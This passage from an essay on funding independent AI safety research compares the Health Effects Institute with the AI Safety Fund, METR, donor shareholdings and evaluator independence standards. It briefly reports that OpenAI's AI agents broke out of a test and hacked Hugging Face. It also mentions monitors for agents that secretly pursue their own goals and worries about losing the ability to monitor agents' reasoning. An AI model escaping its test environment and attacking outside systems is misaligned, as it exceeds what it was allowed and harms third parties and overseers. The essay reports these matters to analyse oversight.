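The Health Effects Institute gives its sponsors no say in choosing investigators, unlike the foundation that handled the money for the alcohol trial. The institute has funded research on vehicle emissions since 1980 with money from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and vehicle manufacturers. Four AI companies and several philanthropic partners started the AI Safety Fund in 2023. It also began with an outside body between the companies and the researchers, but lost that body within two years.

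### A legal duty and a quarrel

In 1977 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to make vehicle companies test the health effects of their emissions. In *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (2022), Greenbaum, then president of the Health Effects Institute, calls what followed "dueling, defensive science". Greenbaum says that the EPA and the companies were on poor terms and that their research did not advance understanding. Neither side had much reason to believe results the other had paid for.

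The EPA's administrator and the companies' chief executives looked for an alternative in 1978 and 1979, and the institute opened in 1980. Its first chair, Archibald Cox, served until 2001. President Nixon had forced him out as the special prosecutor investigating Watergate, so few people could have accused him of giving in to pressure from either sponsor.

The companies contributed partly out of self-interest. The law already required them to test, and a study that the EPA would believe was worth more to them than one it would dismiss.

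### From the question to the published result

The sponsors have the most influence at the start of each five-year cycle, when the institute asks them and other interested groups what they need to know. They can ask for research on particles from tyres and brakes, for example, but they don't decide who does it.

The EPA's administrator and the main industry sponsors must both agree to the members of the Health Effects Institute's board. The board appoints two scientific committees without the sponsors' approval. The institute's 2025 annual report lists directors from medicine, law, engineering and finance, none with a current post at the EPA or a vehicle maker.

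The institute's funding is also supposed to be balanced. As of 2000, the EPA typically provided half the budget, and 28 companies that made or sold vehicles and engines provided the rest. If those companies paid equal shares, each contributed less than 2% of the budget, so the institute could have managed without any one of them more easily than without the EPA.

The Health Effects Institute's Research Committee invites proposals. One recent call offered $2.5 million for a small number of studies lasting two to three years. According to the federal record of the EPA's current grant, reproduced by HigherGov, outside experts evaluate the applications, the committee reviews them again and makes its selection, and the board approves the awards after examining the whole process. The committee oversees the work, and the institute hires contractors to check its quality.

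Scientists can publish in journals, but to guard against selective reporting, they must also give the institute a full report of every analysis they ran. If a pollutant has no effect and a team runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A journal article might describe only the one striking result, but the full report would also show the other 19.

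The Review Committee then examines the report and writes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses. The committee had no part in choosing the study, and people who did may be reluctant to conclude that it was a poor choice. The institute publishes the report and commentary together, whether or not the study found harm.

The institute takes no position on policy. Greenbaum explains that the board feared people would read later findings as a defence of any position the institute had already taken. This restraint also makes it easier for a regulator and the companies it regulates to stay in the same partnership.

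Most of this description comes from the institute itself. Better evidence comes from a dispute in which many people had reason to check its work.

### The Six Cities reanalysis

In the mid-1970s, Harvard researchers began following 8,111 adults in six American cities. They found that death rates were higher where the air contained more fine particles, which are less than 2.5 micrometres across and come largely from burning fuel. A much larger study by the American Cancer Society reached a similar conclusion. In 1997 the EPA relied partly on these studies when it set new national limits on fine particles.

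Industry representatives, members of Congress and some scientists demanded the original data. Critics suspected that smoking, inactivity or some other difference between the cities explained the deaths. But the researchers had promised participants confidentiality, and their universities had rights in the data. The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) describes the compromise, in which Harvard asked the institute in April 1997 to arrange an independent reanalysis and the American Cancer Society later did the same.

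#### Choosing the people

The institute's board appointed a nine-member panel to oversee the work. It excluded anyone who had been affiliated with either study, but not people who had merely spoken publicly about the new limits. Two members, Suresh Moolgavkar and Sverre Vedal, had published criticisms of this kind of evidence. Another critic, Frederick Lipfert, joined a separate advisory board of scientists and interested parties. Opponents of the original studies could easily have dismissed a reanalysis that upheld them without involving any critics.

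Thirteen teams applied to do the reanalysis. The panel looked for experience and an independent outlook, then considered three conflicts of interest: research meant to support one side of the argument over the limits, close ties to the original scientists, and authorship of the EPA's review of the evidence. It chose a team from Canadian universities led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.

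The terms for sharing the data took until March 1998 to settle. Krewski's team had to protect participants' identities, work in a secure computing facility, and return or destroy its copies of the data at the end. The original scientists kept ownership of their data and could comment on the results, but they did not take part in the reanalysis.

#### What the team found

The team first audited a sample of the data and repeated the original calculations. The audit revealed a few errors in how the researchers had coded or included participants, but correcting them did not materially change the results.

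| | Harvard Six Cities | American Cancer Society |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 8,111 | 552,138 |
| Cities with data on fine particles | 6 | 50 |
| Gap between the most and least polluted city, in micrograms per cubic metre | 18.6 | 24.5 |
| Higher death rate across that gap, original study | 26% | 17% |
| Higher death rate across that gap, reanalysis | 28% | 18% |
| Higher death rate per 10 micrograms, calculated from the reanalysis | 14% | 7% |

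The last row puts the studies on the same scale:

ratio of death rates for 10 micrograms = (ratio across the gap)^(10 ÷ gap)

For Six Cities, this gives 1.28^(10 ÷ 18.6), or about 1.14. The reanalysis confirmed both teams' arithmetic, yet the harm from a given amount of pollution was about twice as large in one study as in the other. Education may explain part of this difference. Krewski's team found that the association tended to be stronger among people who had not finished high school, and the American Cancer Society's volunteers were better educated than most Americans.

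The team then tested other explanations for the deaths. Adjusting for exercise, lung function and marital status made no material difference. Adjusting for sulphur dioxide, a gas that came mainly from coal-fired power stations, weakened the association with fine particles. The association also weakened when the team allowed for neighbouring cities, which tend to have similar air and similar death rates and so are not fully independent evidence. It remained in both cases, and the team concluded that more than one pollutant might be responsible.

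A separate review panel thought the work's adjustment for neighbouring cities might have gone too far for fine particles, which spread over whole regions. It also warned that no single study of this kind could prove that pollution caused the deaths. The institute published these criticisms alongside the results.

The findings mostly supported studies that the EPA had used to tighten its limits, although vehicle makers had provided about half of the institute's money. This is good evidence that the firewall worked. But it was an easier test than the alcohol trial would have been. Brewers have no other industry to share the blame with, whereas vehicles are only one source of fine particles, and the sulphur dioxide result suggested that power stations were partly to blame.

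### Disputes over the institute's work

The argument over data continued after the reanalysis because the participants' records remained confidential. In August 2013 the House science committee subpoenaed the EPA for them. In 2017 the epidemiologist James Enstrom, who had received tobacco industry money for research on passive smoking, reanalysed part of the American Cancer Society data and reported no significant link between fine particles and deaths. Researchers from the original study and the reanalysis disputed his methods. HealthDay reports that a follow-up of the Six Cities participants to 1998 again found a link.

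People who thought the original data should be public therefore had a reasonable complaint, because they had to trust the institute's choice of analysts instead of checking the data themselves. Confidential medical records make this hard to avoid, and the institute at least published its methods and described its disagreements.

The process was also slow. The report came out in July 2000, more than three years after Harvard's request and long after the EPA had set its limits. The institute aimed to inform the next review of those limits. That made sense for air pollution, but findings delayed that long would come too late for most AI models.

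The institute may also be too cautious. Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, argues that bodies funded by industry tend to drift towards consensus. Both sponsors must agree to the institute's directors, so either can keep out someone it considers hostile. The sponsors also help set the agenda, so studies that might embarrass them may never be proposed. These risks in the design are not evidence that the sponsors have suppressed a result. In 2025 the institute published a study which found that national tailpipe rules had probably reduced harm to newborns.

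### A smaller public share

Balance depends on the government continuing to pay. Environmental Protection's *EPA Awards $25M to Support HEI Research on Air Quality* (2011) reports a five-year award of $25 million. EPA's *Health Effects Institute (2020-2025)* records another $25 million grant, from April 2020 to March 2025. The next grant began only in September 2025 and provides $15 million over five years. The EPA's contribution to the air pollution programme has fallen from $5 million a year to $3 million, before allowing for inflation.

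The effect was already visible in the institute's accounts for the year to June 2025. EPA grants for air pollution research fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million, perhaps partly because the old grant ended three months before the accounts closed. Industry contributions stayed at about $5.3 million. If they remain at that level and all go to air pollution research, the EPA's new grant will provide about 36% of the joint money instead of half. The accounts do not show how much of the industry money goes to other work, so the EPA's actual share may be closer to half.

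The EPA's contracts for the institute's research on oil, gas and other energy sources more than doubled, from $2.4 million to $5.1 million, so the agency still supplied about 56% of the institute's total revenue. But the energy contracts pay for specified work and cannot replace a grant for studying traffic pollution. The institute's net assets fell by $2.5 million that year, to $5.9 million.

The EPA's budget is uncertain. The president requested $4.16 billion for fiscal 2026, 54% less than the year before (EPA, 2025), but Congress did not cut nearly that much. The House Appropriations Committee (2026) has since proposed cutting $1.8 billion, or 20%, from the 2026 level, which implies that Congress had provided roughly $8.9 billion. The proposal doesn't single out the institute, but the EPA may find it harder to protect a voluntary research partnership if its budget shrinks.

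Equal shares would also offer less protection if the sponsors wanted the same result. In February 2026 the EPA repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which had supported limits on vehicle emissions. Roll Call's *EPA's end to endangerment finding eases rules for carmakers* (2026) reports that the EPA distributed statements from car industry representatives supporting the repeal. The institute studies pollutants that people breathe, not greenhouse gases, so the EPA and carmakers may still disagree about much of its research. But the original partnership drew credibility from their distrust of each other, and a government can start siding with industry while the institute's rules stay the same.

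### The AI Safety Fund

The Frontier Model Forum announced the AI Safety Fund in October 2023. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed, along with the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the Packard Foundation, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the investor Jaan Tallinn. They promised more than $10 million but did not publish each funder's share. The total is less than the Health Effects Institute's revenue for a single year.

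The Meridian Institute, a non-profit that organises collaborations, was to run the fund. Its announcement, *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023), promised an advisory board with a range of views and said that Meridian would draw on the companies' technical and operational expertise. That help could be useful, since few people outside the companies understood the newest models as well. But Meridian did not explain whether company staff could advise on individual proposals, which a firewall would have needed to specify.

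#### Two rounds of grants

The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* (April 2024) said that the first grants would go to researchers the fund had approached, to develop better ways to test models for dangerous abilities and other risks. The fund would publish their results, and an advisory committee would help decide how else to share them. Projects had to study models already deployed, so researchers could not use the grants to examine a model before its release.

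Later that year the fund issued an open call for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content, and received over 100. In December 2025, Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 recipients, who shared more than $5 million, an average of at least $450,000 each. The University of Toronto received a grant to study how groups of AI agents might regulate one another through sanctions. Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests AI models, is building monitors for agents that secretly pursue their own goals.

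Research on these topics could produce findings unwelcome to the companies, which counts against the idea that the fund supported only subjects that were safe for them. The list is not conclusive, though, because the rejected proposals are not public.

#### After Meridian

Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over management of the fund. The Forum has given no other reason for the change and has not said publicly whether it looked for another outside administrator. The fund's size may have been one practical reason not to look, since much of the money had probably been spent and a new administrator would have had to learn the work and charge for it. The Forum's staff also already knew the subject and the companies.

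Still, the companies' own association now manages a fund that the companies once presented as independently run. The Forum says that the 11 winning projects came through a "rigorous review process", but doesn't name the reviewers or say how much of the review took place before the transfer. The Frontier Model Forum's page for the fund, *AI Safety Fund*, lists no outside board, conflict-of-interest rule or independent reviewer. The fund may have kept some of these safeguards privately, in which case the Forum could easily publish them.

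The rest of the money will fund narrow projects on urgent obstacles to AI safety and security. The Forum's involvement matters more for these awards than for the earlier ones, because it will have run the process from the start. It already had a representative on the board that authorised publication of Hong and colleagues' biology trial. The Health Effects Institute's sponsors have no such role in its studies.

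The Health Effects Institute would have been harder to absorb in this way. It is a separate corporation with its own directors, staff and funds, and if its accountants or contractors closed, the board would hire others. The programme Meridian administered had no comparable board, at least publicly, so the loss of Meridian also ended the separation between the companies and the grants.

### How the two arrangements differ

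| | Health Effects Institute | AI Safety Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Legal pressure on companies | A duty since 1977 to test the health effects of emissions | No duty to contribute |
| Public money | About half of core funding for most of its history; less from 2025 | No government funder listed |
| Choice of research | Committee appointed by an independent board | Meridian at first, now the Frontier Model Forum |
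| Review of results | A separate committee, which publishes its comments | No separate reviewer announced |
| Access to the subject | Anyone can sample outdoor air | Anyone can question a public model, but only the developer can grant access to the inside of a closed one |

The AI Safety Fund is easier to abandon because its funders have no legal duty. A vehicle maker that left the Health Effects Institute would still be subject to the Clean Air Act, while an AI company that stops paying into the fund saves money and loses some goodwill. In 2025 the Forum's list of corporate supporters still contained only the four founding members, so their competitors could benefit from the research without paying for it.

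The philanthropies might balance the companies' influence in place of a government. They have no model to sell, and they could refuse to renew their support unless the Forum appointed an independent board. But they cannot regulate the companies or compel them to respond to a finding, whereas the EPA could do both to vehicle makers. The Alignment Project, by contrast, is led by a government but has no published rule to keep its corporate funders from scoring proposals.

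Separate review would be the easiest feature for the AI fund to copy. If the Forum paid three independent scientists $5,000 each per project to assess the 11 projects in the second round, the reviews would cost $165,000, or about 3% of the $5 million in grants. The scientists could publish their comments with each final report, as the Health Effects Institute does. Reviewers with the right skills may be scarce, and many have worked for an AI company, but the reanalysis panel was able to include people with known opinions by looking closely at their actual ties.

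#### Air, records and models

Krewski's team could not audit the pollution measurements in the American Cancer Society's study, so it built a new set from historical records, which required no carmaker's permission, and got essentially the same results. Researchers can likewise test a chatbot through an ordinary account, and Apollo's planned "black box" monitors work from outside a model. But studying a closed model's parameters requires the developer's permission, which the developer can usually withdraw later, as it can with model credits.

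Air pollution research partly shares this problem. Krewski's team could have replaced the pollution data but not the health records, so it could start only because Harvard and the American Cancer Society agreed to give it access to them. The resulting contract is a useful template for AI. A company could let researchers examine a model in a secure facility, forbid them to copy its parameters, and let them keep and publish their own results. The company could add a reply to the final report but could not veto it.

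Harvard, however, asked for the reanalysis. Its scientists were under attack and had good reason to expect that an honest check would help them. An AI company might offer similar access when it is confident about a model and refuse when it is not. The air pollution contract shows how to organise access once both sides have agreed, but not how to solve the harder problem of getting a reluctant company to agree.

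### A common fund for testing

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a larger intermediary for tests of particular AI models. A common fund would choose and pay third-party evaluators, so that no evaluator depended on the company whose model it was testing. Koivula and Tlaie cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which ignored signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts and earning millions from it in consulting fees.

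The leading companies would pay in proportion to their investment:

contribution = 0.05% × capital spending on general-purpose AI

A company spending $19 billion would owe $9.5 million, and one spending $100 billion would owe $50 million. Even the smaller sum is close to the AI Safety Fund's original total. With a formula, the fund also doesn't have to ask for a new donation whenever its work grows.

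Charges based on capital spending would need some adjustment. A company that rents its computing from a cloud provider may have little capital spending of its own, even if it trains one of the most capable models. The cloud provider would pay for the data centre, and the developer would pay little. Companies would also have to decide how much of a data centre counted as general-purpose AI, and they would have an obvious reason to choose a low figure. Total spending on computing, rented or owned, would be a fairer basis, and an outside accountant could certify it.

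Koivula and Tlaie want an independent non-profit to run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Evaluators would have to show experience and good security, and would move to a different company after a set period. They would get enough access to do the work and a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face penalties. These rules address several gaps in the AI Safety Fund, but a voluntary fund can do little to enforce them against a company that would rather leave than pay a penalty.

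Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Forum could start the new fund by expanding the AI Safety Fund, and they cite Meridian's independent management as a model. They published their plan on 31 July 2025, the month after Meridian announced its closure. An assessment fund would need its own board and a rule for replacing the administrator, or it could end up under the companies' control, as the AI Safety Fund did.

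Legislation could create the missing duty. Koivula and Tlaie note that the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act already calls for independent assessments in some circumstances. Illinois will have each company hire its own auditor. A legislature could instead make companies pay into the common fund and let the fund assign the auditor, so that companies would have no reason to shop around for a lenient one.

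#### Money that sponsors cannot withdraw

Wallsten proposes protecting an institution with an irrevocable endowment, which the funder would not control after making the gift. The institution would employ about 14 scholars on $12 million a year, so it would need a $300 million endowment if it spent 4% annually. That is a lot of money for a small staff, but a cut like the EPA's would not affect the institution.

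A permanent endowment also removes a useful pressure to keep research current. The Health Effects Institute has to persuade its sponsors every five years that its questions still matter, and Greenbaum regards renewal as a chance to refresh the research. An endowed body could carry on with outdated work for decades. An endowment that lasts perhaps 15 years would reduce that risk while still protecting the institution from the next budget or election.

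Wallsten's scholars would study companies, incentives and institutions, so they would not need access to private models. Developers' control over access would not limit this work, but only because the design leaves out the research that most needs access. The design could support studies of whether companies keep their safety promises, but others would have to examine the models.

#### Ratings for children's products

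In 2026, Common Sense Media, a non-profit best known for advising parents about films and games, announced the Youth AI Safety Institute, which tests AI products from the outside. Duffy reports in *Child safety lab launching 'independent crash testing' for AI tools* that the institute will start with $20 million a year. Its backers include Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation, Pinterest and the Walton Family Foundation.

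The institute's staff will try to provoke unsafe behaviour in products that young people use, then publish ratings for parents and benchmarks for companies. Common Sense has already rated products including ChatGPT and Grok on a scale from minimal to unacceptable risk. A tester with an account can see much of what a teenager would see, so the institute doesn't depend on the companies for basic access. But it would need their help to find out why a chatbot gave dangerous advice, or how often it did so in millions of private conversations.

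Common Sense says that funders will have no say in the institute's operation or research. The advisory board includes academics, a paediatrician and John Giannandrea, formerly Apple's head of AI strategy. These are good signs, but an advisory board is different from a governing board that chooses the tests and protects the budget. Duffy's report doesn't give the companies' shares of the $20 million or the length of their commitments. Common Sense also has to manage a separate partnership with OpenAI, announced in January 2024, to produce guidance and educational materials on AI.

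The comparison with crash tests overlooks a difference in who pays. Car insurers fund the best-known private crash tests in the United States, through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. They save money when cars protect their occupants, so they want a weak design to get a bad rating. Anthropic may want children's products to be safe, but it gains customers from a good rating and could lose them from a bad one. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that insurers could offer AI companies lower premiums for passing credible assessments. Insurers facing large claims might also pay for the tests, but laws would first have to make AI companies clearly liable for the harm.

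## The Wellcome Trust's company shares and donors who own AI stock

Foundation grants can make a research programme less dependent on company money, unless the foundation's own wealth consists of company shares. The Wellcome Trust, which helped fund the Structural Genomics Consortium and the COVID-19 Therapeutics Accelerator, was the sole owner of a drug company for its first fifty years. Some of the largest donors to AI safety research now own shares in frontier AI companies.

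### How the Trust sold its company

When the businessman Henry Wellcome died in 1936, he left all the shares in his drug company to a new charity, the Wellcome Trust. The Trust paid for medical research out of the company's dividends, so poor sales of the company's medicines could reduce the Trust's funding for laboratories. The trustees began selling the shares in 1986.

| Year | What the Trust did | Price per share | Share of the company left |
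|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Sold shares worth £200 million when the company joined the stock market | £1.20 | 75% |
| 1992 | Sold shares worth more than £2 billion | £8 | 40% |
| 1995 | Accepted a takeover by Glaxo, a rival that valued the whole company at £9 billion | £10 | None |

A share that the trustees sold for £1.20 in 1986 would have fetched £8 six years later. The proceeds would have had to earn about 37% a year elsewhere to match that gain. But the trustees could not have known that the price would rise so much, and it could also have fallen.

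After the 1995 sale, the Trust owned shares in the merged company because Glaxo had paid partly in its own stock, but by then the Trust also had other investments worth billions. Its endowment has since grown to more than £35 billion. Its largest holdings in recent years have included Microsoft and Alphabet, so even a well-diversified medical charity has some financial interest in how AI companies perform.

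### The Concorde trial

While the Trust was selling shares in its company, the company faced an awkward question about how long the benefits of AZT, the first approved treatment for HIV, would last. In 1989 an American trial found that AZT delayed illness in people who had the virus but no symptoms. Most people with HIV were in this group, so the finding greatly enlarged the potential market. But the trial had followed participants for only about a year.

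The Concorde trial followed people for longer. Britain's Medical Research Council and the French AIDS research agency, both public bodies, ran and funded it, and Wellcome supplied the drug and matching placebo. From 1988 to 1991, doctors in Britain, Ireland and France enrolled 1,749 people without symptoms. They assigned 877 at random to take AZT immediately and 872 to take a placebo until they fell ill or their immune systems clearly weakened. The investigators published the final results in *The Lancet* in April 1994.

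| Outcome after three years | AZT at once | AZT deferred |
|---|---|---|
| Alive | 92% | 94% |
| AIDS or death | 18% | 18% |
| Earlier HIV-related illness, AIDS or death | 29% | 32% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. But people who took AZT immediately had more CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, for up to three years. If the investigators had chosen the cell count as their endpoint, they would have reported a success. Instead, they warned other researchers not to assume that a higher count meant better health.

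The trial compared policies of immediate and deferred treatment rather than AZT with no AZT, because 418 people in the deferred group started the drug at some point. It also tested AZT alone, and a large trial in 2015 found that people without symptoms do benefit from starting modern combinations of HIV drugs early.

When the first results of the Concorde trial came out in 1993, Wellcome argued that they did not overturn the earlier evidence for early treatment. The argument had some merit, because Concorde also found signs of an early benefit, but that benefit faded.

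The Trust did not fund Concorde, and there is no sign that it tried to influence the trial. But a bad result could reduce the value of its Wellcome shares. If bad news about a drug cut the value of a £6 billion company by a tenth, the Trust would lose £450 million with a 75% stake or £240 million with a 40% stake. Two public bodies controlled the trial, which protected it from that financial interest. AZT was also already on sale, so Wellcome had limited power to stop anyone from studying it.

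### AI fortunes behind safety grants

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, created the foundation Good Ventures. It is the founding partner of Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety research. A charity of theirs also owns a stake in Anthropic. Forbes reported that the couple had moved the shares into an unnamed non-profit vehicle in early 2025, and Forbes valued the shares at $500 million that November, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*. Forbes later put the holding at no more than 0.8% of the company. In May 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, which would make 0.8% worth $7.7 billion.

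Moskovitz replied to critics that the shares "are entirely in our foundation", with "no personal benefit". Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, said the shares had not gone to Coefficient itself. Protos found that Good Ventures' latest available tax filing lists $10.1 billion in assets but doesn't name Anthropic, because it groups private investments together.

How much the couple's giving depends on Anthropic therefore varies enormously with the valuation. Suppose the Anthropic shares come on top of the $10.1 billion. At $500 million they would be about 5% of the total. At $7.7 billion they would be 43%, slightly more than the Wellcome Trust's remaining stake in its drug company after the 1992 sale. The effect of bad news on a donor is

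fall in endowment = share of endowment in the company × fall in the company's value

If Anthropic lost half its value, the endowment would shrink by about 2% in the first case and 22% in the second. The 22% figure assumes the largest stake Forbes thought possible. Still, a donor can become heavily dependent on one company without buying more shares.

The OpenAI Foundation is closer to the Wellcome Trust before 1986. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the non-profit foundation received a stake of about 26% in the company, worth around $130 billion at the time, and kept the power to appoint the company's directors. Almost the same people sat on both boards. The foundation promised an initial $25 billion for health research and protecting society against AI's risks. It could afford this only because of the value of OpenAI, whose products create some of those risks.

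Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that all the company's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that staff had pledged shares worth billions. The donors can choose which causes to support, so nobody knows how much will go to AI safety.

Much of this money will not be available until the companies go public, because owners of private shares cannot easily sell them. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reports Berger's projection that AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list. That sum covers every cause, but a fortieth of it would be $1 billion, the amount Coefficient expected its own AI safety grants to exceed in 2026. In early November Anthropic was planning to list later that month, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development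 amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Stan concludes that outside scrutiny of AI companies is becoming a "derivative" of the companies' valuations. That fairly describes where new money may come from, but it overstates how much present funding depends on those valuations, since Moskovitz made most of his fortune from Facebook. Owning AI shares also doesn't mean a donor will favour weak research. Donors have given the shares away or promised to, so a fall in price reduces their influence and future grants, not their personal comfort. That is a weaker motive than a shareholder's ordinary greed, though a donor who believes their grants save lives may care about the price just as much.

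### METR's money and METR's access

The donors' shares matter most when their grants pay for someone to inspect a company, because the findings could affect its share price. Coefficient supports Redwood Research with a $36 million grant. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. OpenAI then brought in two outside groups, Redwood and METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons. So a funder with ties to Anthropic's shareholders was supporting a group that investigated Anthropic's main rival. There is no evidence that this affected Redwood's findings, but a medical journal would expect researchers to disclose a similar tie.

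METR has tried to avoid the most obvious conflict of interest. It says on its website that it accepts no compensation for assessing the risks of AI systems. Donors pay for the work instead. In August 2026 METR announced commitments of about $71 million over six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, according to CNBC (2026). Protos doubled the $71 million to get an annual rate of $142 million, but donors may not repeat such commitments every six months and may spread the payments over several years.

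Because METR refuses company fees, it depends more on donors, and therefore on where their wealth comes from. It still accepts in-kind contributions from companies including Anthropic and OpenAI, which have given it access to their models and free tokens, the units in which they meter a model's use. With $71 million in commitments, METR could probably buy a lot of ordinary use, but it still needs a company's agreement to get unreleased models, internal records or interviews with staff.

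#### The critics' case

In September 2026, the writer Kevin Bass made the broadest version of the financial argument, alleging that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares helped fund both METR, which then reviewed Anthropic too kindly, and journalism that exaggerated the dangers of AI to raise the company's value. Protos reported the claims without verifying them. METR states in its conflict-of-interest policy that it has never received payment for an assessment that identifies a company and that it "strives to be supported by broad and independent funders".

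Other critics point to personal ties. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently moved to METR. A METR spokesperson replied that METR takes no money from frontier AI companies and that Christiano joined the board only after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials add that the field is small and that people who have worked inside the companies are well placed to test their models.

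The reply about timing is partly reasonable, but the talks that lead to a board seat usually begin before the appointment. The point about expertise is true but doesn't answer the objection, because the Health Effects Institute's reanalysis panel also needed people who knew the field and still excluded those with close ties to the original studies.

#### What Anthropic allowed METR to publish

METR's 2026 study of Anthropic is better evidence than METR's list of donors. From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined internal data on training, computing and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also reviewed a public risk report Anthropic issued in August and, KSL reports, said it "overall understates the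 level of acceleration".

An evaluator controlled by a company would be unlikely to write that. The result was embarrassing because Amodei had called for slower progress while METR was doing its study. But it was less damaging than a serious product fault would have been, because investors about to buy shares may like to hear that a company is improving quickly.

Anthropic had a contractual right to remove non-public information. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, according to METR, the company used this right to cut most of the evidence METR found most useful for its conclusions. Readers therefore had to trust METR's judgement more than METR thought ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the cuts made the work harder to check. He defended them in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development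 Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up.

Both reasons are plausible, and the second is a genuine safety concern. But the party that judged what was dangerous to reveal also stood to gain from secrecy. Under an arrangement like the Six Cities contract, an independent reviewer could read the deleted passages and judge whether they support METR's conclusions.

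METR has nevertheless become freer to publish its findings. It has said that nobody should call its early work on GPT-4 and Claude an audit, because its confidentiality agreements with the companies gave it no right to share its findings with outsiders. By 2026 it could publish an unwelcome conclusion about a company's rate of progress, though not all the reasons for it.

#### Evaluators that companies pay

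Anthropic is also paying for some evaluation directly. In September 2026 it said staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, would work inside Anthropic to test its safeguards. According to CNBC, Anthropic said it was funding the work itself because the matter was urgent, but that long-term funding should come "from pooled or government sources". Accenture had another reason to keep Anthropic happy, because the two companies had announced a commercial partnership in December 2025.

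Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked CNBC whether an auditor's business would "dry up" after an unfavourable report. A donor-funded evaluator has less reason to fear losing a fee, but it may still lose the access it needs to do evaluations.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR.

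The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account of the three researchers' dismissal. OpenAI suspected them of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal designs of its models. Its security staff called them in and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some had set their messages to the outside researcher to disappear. A week later, OpenAI summoned them to separate meetings at the same time and dismissed them.

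OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken "clear policies for handling sensitive information", and that it had not punished anyone for raising safety concerns. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. OpenAI has not published its evidence.

The researchers dispute OpenAI's account. Korbak said that OpenAI gave him no details and put nothing in writing. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that "talking to METR was my job". He believed he was fired for repeatedly warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni said that a manager had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups. He denied sharing any company secrets. All three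 had been raising concerns about new model designs that might be harder to understand.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company is entitled to protect its designs, and disappearing messages are a fair reason for suspicion, though many people use them routinely. Without a written explanation, OpenAI's account is harder to assess. But both sides agree that contact with an outside safety organisation was part of the reason OpenAI gave.

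That could affect evaluators even if every accusation is true. Evaluators get much of their information from employees who know which records to ask for. Balesni said former colleagues now feared OpenAI would search their phones for messages to outsiders. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three warned of a chilling effect and urged the company to keep working with outside researchers, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

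The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluation. It has since disclosed a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood worked inside the company, although METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings. OpenAI's work with METR therefore continued, but the company still decided whom outsiders could talk to and what they could publish.

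### What AEF-1 asks about money

Evaluators have written rules for their own independence in AEF-1, a standard that the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published in December 2025. The non-profit evaluator Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance*.

Section 2.2 of AEF-1 requires that the "system provider", the company whose AI system is under test, did not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator. This wording alone does not forbid the company from paying the evaluator. An evaluator that earns half its income from one company might deny that the company controls it, and AEF-1's readers would have to judge whether it does.

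Section 2.4 has a general rule that the evaluator must clearly disclose any potential conflict of interest relevant to the evaluation, followed by more specific questions. Item 3 covers equity stakes, including any that a competitor of the tested company holds in the evaluator. Item 5 covers whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the company or one of its direct competitors.

The AI Evaluator Forum went further in its open letter of September 2026, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, which responded to companies' promises to let evaluators work inside them with employee-like access. The letter says that frontier AI companies should not own or govern these evaluators, or do other significant business with them. It also rules out any payment or reward that depends on the findings. Accenture seems to fail the condition on other business. METR goes beyond the letter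 by refusing all payment for risk assessments, including the fixed fees that the letter allows.

#### Bak-Coleman's objections

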